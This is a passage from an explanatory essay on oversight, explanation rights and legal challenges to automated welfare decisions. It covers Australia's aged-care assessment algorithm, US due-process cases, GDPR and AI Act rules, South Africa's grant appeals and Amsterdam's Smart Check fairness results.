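None of this concerned benefits, and a bank employee has different aims from a welfare official. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker might take eligibility rules more seriously. But discrimination is hard to see from a single file. A loan officer reviewing one woman's refusal can't tell that the system would have approved a man with the same income, and Dana's caseworker would have the same difficulty.

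Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found less reason to worry about automation bias. They gave people in the Netherlands advice about a fictional personnel decision at a school, telling some it came from an algorithm and others a human expert. In three studies, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second study, members of the public were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

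This is good evidence that officials don't trust an algorithm more than a colleague, but it doesn't show that they catch the algorithm's errors. An official who accepts equally bad advice from both would show no automation bias in this comparison, but Dana would still be refused.

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff overrode many of the wrong scores, and they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval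 to overrule it.

These were real decisions by experienced staff, which makes the result more convincing than an experiment with invented cases. The staff had also heard what the caller said, which the score did not take into account, so they could notice that a score of 4 didn't fit a frightening call. In the Dutch childcare case, the officials who received high scores without reasons couldn't make that comparison, and neither could the Los Angeles caseworkers, who saw only a question and a suggestion.

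Having the relevant information isn't always enough for caseworkers to catch errors. The Michigan officials who took part in fraud findings presumably had access to the files, but the agency later reversed nearly half of those findings.

### Working conditions in welfare offices

Experiments usually give people enough time and let them disagree without consequences. Caseworkers in welfare offices cannot count on either, as the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) points out. She has spent years studying Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help a person could get, but staff could change it if they thought the program was wrong.

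Caseworkers did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures. Explanations at the time included heavy time pressure, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the program was objective. If those explanations are right, training staff to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless the offices also gave them more time and made it safe to disagree.

An agency can measure how well caseworkers catch the system's errors by putting claims with known errors into their normal workload and counting how many they catch. A low override rate alone doesn't show that staff are missing errors, because they would also rarely overrule an excellent program. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose an agency plants 50 errors and caseworkers catch 12, or 24 per cent. If the software makes 300 mistakes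 in 10,000 claims and staff catch real errors at the same rate, they will correct 72 and miss 228, despite reviewing every claim.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that a caseworker who can see the system's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), one of the more realistic experiments, had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, while the researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. The explanation was a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

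| AI model | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the harm remained even though the overlays for these models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

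Making the model easier to understand doesn't necessarily help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at. A caseworker with a screen full of contributions and weights may likewise overlook an odd payslip.

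Language models' written explanations can be more persuasive than they should be. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers from a model, with or without an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

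The result for sources fits an earlier finding about mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task alone. A person can quickly see whether a route drawn through a difficult maze crosses a wall. A written description of the route is much less useful, because following it may take as long as solving the maze.

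An explanation that points to a discrepancy in the file should therefore help a caseworker more than a list of the main factors, because she can check the discrepancy in seconds. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the policy text word for word, and they are now testing whether this improves accuracy. They are less hopeful about general warnings that the chatbot can be wrong, and such warnings may also discourage people from following correct advice. Confidence scores can raise trust without improving accuracy, especially when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

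### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

A caseworker who spots an error may not be able to correct it. Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for care that helps older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another rates how urgently the person needs help, and assessors can't override either result.

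The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The health department says the tool is a rule-based process rather than AI (HelloCare, 2025), and the national auditor, ANAO, also calls it a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*. A rule-based system like this ought to be the easiest kind to check.

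Assessors had expected to have more say. Under official guidance from May 2025, they could accept or adjust the tool's results, HelloCare reported. But officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If both reports are right, the guidance described a power that the government had decided to remove a year earlier.

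An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that officials called assessment delegates decide each older person's funding level under the Aged Care Act. They must use the method the rules prescribe, which in practice means accepting the algorithm's result, so their role in the decision is largely formal.

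The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the arrangement in parliament in February 2026, saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is true, but entering the facts is different from judging whether the result makes sense. Suppose an assessor correctly records that a woman can wash herself if her husband helps, then learns that he is about to have an operation. If none of the tool's questions covers this, every answer can be accurate and the funding level still be too low.

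The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed human assessors when the tool produced an inappropriate result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. HelloCare (2026) reported that one assessor resigned in protest and that assessors compared the process to "Russian roulette".

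The government first responded by letting assessors correct errors in a completed assessment, which critics dismissed as a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps if someone ticked the wrong box, but if all the answers are right, an assessor can get a higher level only by entering something untrue. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, also announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that it did not cover human oversight.

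iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that by July the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. This is probably a small share, since the department had carried out more than 200,000 assessments in the year before the programme began. But the number of requests is a poor guide to the error rate, because an older person who doesn't know how the tool reached its result can't easily tell whether it made a mistake. Overrides would have been better evidence, because each one would have shown the department a case where a trained assessor disagreed with the algorithm, along with the assessor's reason.

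In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman found that these were run on earlier versions of the tool and under earlier legislation. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so nobody has shown how often the algorithm is wrong.

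The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also doubted that the department understood its own rules. He said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He recommended a law letting assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department has a case for consistency, since funding is limited and two assessors might give similar people different amounts. But it could allow overrides, require a written reason for each one and check whether some assessors use them far more than others.

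The Senate had already passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement rather than replace it, but iTnews reported in July that the lower house had not passed it. On 26 November, a Senate committee again called for an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms, and extended its inquiry until November 2027, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has instead promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman doubts that sending wrong results to the department for review will be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

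## What reasons is a claimant owed in law?

Dana can appeal, but she can't tell from "income over limit" what to dispute. The agency may have misread the payslip, added somebody else's wages, counted two people in her household instead of three, or used last year's limit. She would need different evidence for each mistake. If the notice said that the agency had treated her two-week payslip as one week's pay, she could point out the error in one sentence.

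Legislators and judges require agencies to give reasons mainly so that people can challenge decisions. Written reasons also let an appeal judge compare the agency's reasoning with the rule, and an official who has to name a lawful ground may notice that there isn't one. Most of these duties are older than the software agencies use to decide claims, so courts are still working out how much of a program's calculation an agency has to reveal.

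### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure. In 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments. New York City gave recipients seven days' notice before ending their payments and let them object in writing, but offered a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who loses her aid by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits.

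The Court also required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" for ending the payments. Recipients had to have a chance to present evidence and question witnesses against them, and the official deciding the case had to give reasons and identify the evidence behind them. These requirements are awkward for an agency that relies on a risk score, because Dana can't question a score of 0.81 the way she could question an investigator about her address history.

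Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error (and how far another safeguard would reduce it), and the cost to the government. Error rates can therefore matter in court, and an agency that has never measured its errors has no figure to present. Michigan's agency would have struggled to argue that the risk was small, because its automated fraud findings were wrong in 85 per cent of cases.

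*Goldberg* was about people who already received aid. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution gives first-time applicants such as Dana the same protection, so they depend more on the rules of each programme. Medicaid law, for example, requires agencies to state the reasons for an intended action in the notice, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

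### Idaho's secret budget formula

That case concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Medicaid gives each of them an annual budget for care. An assessor records what help the person needs, and a formula turns that record into a dollar figure. When the state cut many of these budgets, participants sued. According to Courthouse News, they claimed the Department of Health and Welfare had not explained the cuts and had refused to disclose the "secret" formula behind them.

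In 2014, federal judge Lynn Winmill found the notices inadequate. They mentioned several factors that might have affected a budget but did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014).

Suppose a participant's budget falls from $50,000 to $40,000. If the cut came from an assessor recording that he can now cook for himself, his sister can testify that he can't. If it came from a change in the state's formula, her testimony won't help and he needs a statistician. If the notice mentions both possibilities, he won't know which witness he needs.

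In 2015, an appeals court upheld an injunction against the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, says in *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* that the injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year. Winmill's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) also recites a requirement that the notice contain "an individualized explanation" when the department denies someone's service plan.

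In the 2016 decision, Winmill ruled on the formula as well as the notices, finding it too unreliable to satisfy due process. One of the participants' lawyers later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors, then fitted the formula to the rest. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit*, the court gave the department 90 days to propose four plans, the first of which was to fix the budget tool.

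If the department had only improved its notices, participants would have received accurate explanations of bad budgets set with a flawed formula. Idaho's participants won more than Arkansas's did, because the courts that ruled against Arkansas's home-care algorithm dealt only with notice. But Winmill's district court ruling doesn't bind other judges, so it is better read as an example of what due process can require than as a national rule.

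### A risk model that Dutch judges could not check

The Dutch government defended a secret model in court and lost. The model, System Risk Indication (SyRI), linked records from many public bodies on subjects such as work, housing, debts and benefits to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities ran it on particular neighbourhoods. If SyRI flagged someone, officials received a risk report and could open an investigation. The government would not publish the model or its indicators because it thought fraudsters would adapt their behaviour.

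In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government denied that SyRI used deep learning, but the civil rights groups that had sued suspected that it did. The judges said they could not tell who was right because the government had shown them neither the model nor the indicators.

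The judges found that nobody could check whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and that the law lacked the safeguards to make up for this. They did not find that it had discriminated. Officials also did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so someone could be investigated without learning that there was a report to dispute. The government did not appeal.

The participants in Idaho had to obtain the formula before they could show what was wrong with it, whereas in The Hague the government's secrecy helped its challengers win. The Hague approach is much better for claimants, who can rarely prove a fault in something they haven't seen, but it depended on judges treating the use of people's data as an interference that the state had to justify.

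### When a score counts as a decision

Suppose Dana lives in the European Union. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), her rights depend heavily on whether software alone decided her claim. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A program's overnight refusal of food aid is clearly such a decision.

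An official's signature doesn't necessarily change this. European data protection regulators have advised that the official must have the authority and competence to change the result. Australia's assessment delegates, who have to accept the aged care algorithm's funding level, would probably fail that test if it applied to them.

Benefits agencies will normally rely on the exception to Article 22 that allows a government to authorise automated decisions by law, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards.

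A risk score is harder to classify, because the organisation that calculates it may not be the one that acts on it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

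The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because only the lender would have to give one and it would not have SCHUFA's information.

The same reasoning could cover many benefits systems in which an official formally decides. Polish caseworkers left the program's classification of unemployed people unchanged in more than 99 per cent of cases, so they seem to have drawn strongly on it. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers Dana's score of 0.81, because the score only leads to a review. An agency could argue that a review is not a significant effect, though Dana might disagree if the review held back her payments for six weeks. The judges in The Hague thought that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but they left open whether Article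 22 covered it.

### What the agency has to tell her

If Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles Dana to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system. In February 2025, the Court of Justice largely sided with the individual in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated them a poor risk.

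The Court held that the credit agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation also had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

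The sentence with over a hundred "because" clauses from the Rotterdam model would fail this standard, even though it is close to faithful, and so would "We considered your income, address and other factors". An agency could probably satisfy the Court with a counterfactual such as "if you had reported two months ago instead of six, we would not have reviewed your claim". But where several changes would have made a difference, the ruling does not require the agency to mention the one most embarrassing to it.

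The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the ruling. An agency that lets a language model refuse claims and then sends out the model's own explanation is describing a procedure it hasn't checked. Dana's refusal may have depended on a phrase in her employer's letter, while the explanation refers to income. If the agency can't find out which of these led to the refusal, it can't honestly say it has met the standard. This is an inference from a credit case, and no court has yet applied it to a language model in a benefits office.

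Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much to disclose. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A vendor can therefore no longer refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret, although a judge may see the full details when the claimant does not.

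The GDPR also lets governments pass laws that restrict access rights for important public objectives, including social security, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. An agency might use such a law to withhold the indicators in a fraud model.

Even a perfect answer under Article 15 of the GDPR would explain only how the system used Dana's data. Her right to a lawful decision comes from national law, such as the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, which requires every decision to rest on sound reasons. If the agency replies that its program treated $850 as weekly pay, it has complied with the GDPR, but its reply shows that the decision had no sound reason.

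### The AI Act and its missing rule engines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score that only selects claims for investigation is harder to classify, because the Act's list doesn't mention selection. Systems that perform a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, but not if they profile people, as risk scores do.

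Article 13 requires suppliers to give agencies instructions that let staff interpret the system's output, and information about its accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The experiments described earlier suggest that a caseworker with the power to reverse a wrong output may still not notice that it is wrong.

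Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the part that most directly concerns claimants, lets a person ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that an official makes with the system's help. The decision must significantly affect the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

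| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision, or others draw strongly on its score | A lawful exception, with safeguards |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The decision falls under Article 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The system is high-risk | Usable instructions and effective human oversight |
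| AI Act, Article 86 | An official or agency relies on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the decision's main elements |

The Act leaves a large gap in benefits cases. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the rule engine that misread Dana's payslip or Robodebt's averaging formula. Both could do serious harm without any machine learning, and a claimant would have to rely on the GDPR and national law instead.

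Most of the high-risk duties for benefits systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the original Act, authorities had until August 2030 to make systems that were in use before the start date comply.

It is less certain when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules and the duties of suppliers and users. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under the proposal it kept its original date of August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the proposal postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. An agency could argue that Article 86 therefore covers no systems until December 2027.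 A claimant who wants an explanation before then can rely more safely on the GDPR.

### An appeal without new evidence

In South Africa, claimants can know why they were refused a grant but have no way to respond. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults under 60 with almost no income. The government checks applications against official databases and bank records, and rejects anyone who appears to receive more than R624 a month.

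A bank record shows that money arrived, but not what it was for. Under the government's approach, any deposit could count as income, even a short-term loan or money that belonged to someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy their mother's medicine. The agency refuses her because the deposit is above the R624 limit. The explanation "Your account shows funds above the limit" is faithful to how the agency decided, but she knows it is misleading because the money was for her mother's medicine.

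She could appeal, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence she had not given the agency when she applied. The online form accepted only the documents it asked for, so her brother's letter could never reach the tribunal. Under this rule, a reviewer would almost certainly repeat the original mistake, because he would have the same form and bank record.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge, Twala (2025), wrote that the government was right to guard against fraud but could not use safeguards to cut the number of eligible people or save money. The government's own lawyers had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The court required that refused applicants be able to submit new evidence, according to the law firm Fasken's summary, *Breaking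 barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025). It also found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement from the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the case.

Some accounts attribute too much of the fall in grant recipients to the software. Wits University says that 16 million people benefited at the start and 5.6 million in 2022. According to Twala's judgment, nearly 16 million people applied in March 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million the next month. The government had also just lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, and many people lost the grant because of that change, regardless of how accurately the software applied it.

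The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. The 33 per cent figure would be damning if correct. The appeal figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the ban on new evidence almost every appeal would fail whether the first decision was right or wrong.

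The agency's lawyer pointed to free call centres and kiosks where staff help people apply, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). These services answer the complaint about online-only applications, but they wouldn't help the woman with R700 in her account, because her form was already correct.

The judges reserved their decision and still had not ruled when officials later briefed a parliamentary committee, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. South African law normally suspends an order while an appeal is pending. About eight million people receive the grant in the meantime, and the government is delaying its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

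### Source code in Spain and new powers elsewhere

In Spain, a non-profit newsroom called Civio went further than asking for reasons and requested a program's source code. The program, BOSCO, helps decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, and Civio had found that it was turning away some eligible people. The government refused the 2018 request, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code.

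BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer who reads the code can find the line that causes a rejection and compare it with the law. Civio or a charity can do this once on behalf of all applicants. The ruling would help much less with a language model. Even with BOSCO, an applicant would need her own data to know which line applied to her.

Other governments have been widening the range of decisions that software may make. A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, provides for automated "evaluative determinations". The scheme's legislation requires a judgement about whether a support is "reasonable and necessary". Unlike checking someone's age or residence, this takes evaluation, and two careful officials can disagree about it. A claimant who loses on such a point needs to know what counted against her and how much.

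Australian statutes often treat a computer's output as the decision of the official responsible. Without such a clause, an automated letter may have no legal standing. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a court held that a computer-generated letter to a taxpayer was not a decision because no official had gone through the process of deciding. Parliament can solve that problem by adding a clause, but the clause can't create reasons for the computer's output.

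New Zealand's government introduced the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, says it would allow automated decisions on any benefit and that these decisions should stay with frontline caseworkers. New Zealand's Official Information Act already entitles people to a written statement of the facts an agency found, the information it relied on and its reasons. Unless Parliament changes that, the ministry will owe the same statement when software makes the decision, and it would be wise to check that the software can supply one.

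### Does access to evidence win cases?

The South African and Idaho cases suggest that claimants need more than an explanation, which is Stewart's central argument. In his survey of 168 legal cases, described earlier, people nearly always won if they obtained evidence about the system and nearly always lost if they didn't. Among those with evidence, the success rate was between 92 and 94 per cent whether he rated the explanation they had received as detailed, vague or missing. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

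The gap is just as wide in the 30 cases he classifies as government benefits cases, 23 of which had ended. Claimants won all 20 of the finished cases in which they had some access to evidence, and one of the three in which they had none.

That doesn't show that evidence causes people to win. Suppose there are 100 strong cases and 100 weak ones, and that strong cases succeed 95 per cent of the time and weak ones 10 per cent, with or without evidence. Lawyers and judges can often recognise a strong case, so 90 of the strong cases get access to evidence but only 10 of the weak ones do. The success rates are then

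with access: (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.10) ÷ 100 = 86.5%

without access: (10 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.10) ÷ 100 = 18.5%

Evidence never affected the outcome in these invented cases, yet people who had it won more than four times as often as people who didn't. Stewart concedes the point about selection but still concludes that what an organisation tells people matters far less than whether they can verify it, which is a stronger claim than his data can support.

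His classification of the cases adds to the doubt. He lists SyRI as a case with full access, though the judges said they had seen neither the model nor its indicators. If SyRI is counted as a case without evidence, challengers won two of the four benefits cases in that group, rather than one of three. He also lists the Dutch childcare affair as a case with full access, but parents there received files that were almost completely blacked out, and most of the facts emerged through the same inquiry that vindicated them.

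Several of the 30 cases aren't about benefits, including disputes over British exam grades and visa applications, and two entries for the same Post Office accounting software. In another case, the winner was the state of Indiana, which sued IBM over a failed welfare computer system. The paper's text describes three cases from other fields as failing despite access to evidence, but its appendix lists all three as having no access. One person coded all the cases.

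### A right to test the system

Stewart's case for giving people evidence doesn't depend on these numbers, because even if most disputes failed, it would be unfair to make someone dispute a calculation she can't check. He proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of a decision against her, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file to a copy of the system and see the results. The organisation would have to keep the version of the system that decided her case, and if it had not, a reviewer would presume in her favour. If a change that ought to be irrelevant reversed the result, she could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

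This would work well for the weekly-pay error. Dana could enter her pay as $1,842 a month instead of $850 every two weeks. The amounts are equal, so the decision should stay the same, but the rule engine would now approve her. She could show that something was wrong without reading the code.

For fraud scores, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives, to stop people from learning how to avoid detection. He sorts other areas into tiers, with full access for employment, housing, credit, healthcare and criminal justice. Government benefits don't appear in any tier, which is odd because 30 of his cases involve them. A claimant would also have to guess what to change, and someone who has just lost her food aid may not have the time. Stewart suggests publicly funded advisers and standard tests that run automatically, which would help if they were funded.

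A language model would make the test harder to interpret. Take the earlier example of a model that recommends refusing Dana in two runs out of ten, and suppose her refusal came from one of those two. If she changes only her first name and runs it again, there is an 80 per cent chance that the model will recommend approval, even if her name has no effect. She would reasonably conclude that it was prejudiced against people called Dana. To check whether her name mattered, she would have to run both versions many times. With 25 runs of each she could detect a large effect, but that would use all 50 of her attempts on a single question.

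## Can decisions be built so that their reasons can be checked?

Stewart's test would let Dana probe a finished system from outside, using 50 altered files and a lot of guesswork. An agency could instead design the system so that a reviewer can see what led to her refusal. It could use a statistical model simple enough to read, write the eligibility law itself as code, or let a language model collect the facts while a separate program checks them against the rules.

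### Models simple enough to read

A person can follow each step from input to output in an interpretable model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use such models and stop trying to explain opaque ones. She pointed out that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. If an explanation matches in only nine cases out of ten, the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

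Rudin rejects the common objection that simple models make more mistakes, calling it a myth for data that fits neatly into a table, such as ages, dates and amounts. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the same data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

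The COMPAS comparison is limited evidence because both methods were right only about two-thirds of the time, and reoffending may be too hard to predict for a complicated model to do better. Complicated models clearly do better with photographs and free text, which Rudin's claim about tables doesn't cover. But fraud scores for benefits mostly use tables, and they don't seem very accurate to begin with. Most of the people whom Rotterdam's 500-tree model flagged had probably done nothing wrong, so a city could reasonably give up a little accuracy for a model that its staff can read. It can measure how much accuracy it would lose by training both kinds of model on the same records and comparing them on people it chose at random.

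Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when agencies could still choose between a readable model and an opaque one, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli is right about reading an employer's letter, but comparing $1,842 with $2,000 doesn't require a learned model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried something close to what Rudin recommends. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. When journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

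Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it adds up many small decision trees, but each tree uses only one input, or sometimes a pair. The trees for one input combine into a curve that a developer can plot. Suppose an applicant starts at 0.40, though real software adds on a different scale. The model adds 0.10 because she has received welfare before and 0.12 because of her assets, then subtracts 0.03 because of her housing. Her total of 0.59 is above Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, so the model flags her. Anyone can see that she would have scored 0.49 without the earlier welfare claim.

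The model had 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's. The 15 inputs covered address, housing, income, assets and previous benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. They did not include gender or nationality, although the designers knew that other inputs could stand in for both.

The training data had common faults. It came from past investigations, and more than half the records were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff using the old method had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label depended partly on the opinion of whoever assigned it.

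Before using the model on live claims, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained figures for the first version of the model, which show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
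| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. These results can differ because the share of applicants who warranted investigation, in the city's own judgement, was different in each group. The figures imply that this share was about 60 per cent for the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47 per cent for the Dutch applicants.

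The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants did about 30 per cent worse than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as Westerners. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training records. Among records labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and they did the opposite for the other records. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, but full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before.

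When groups have different starting rates, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, but a more accurate model can still improve on several of them. Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole and says that less bias by one definition always means more by another.

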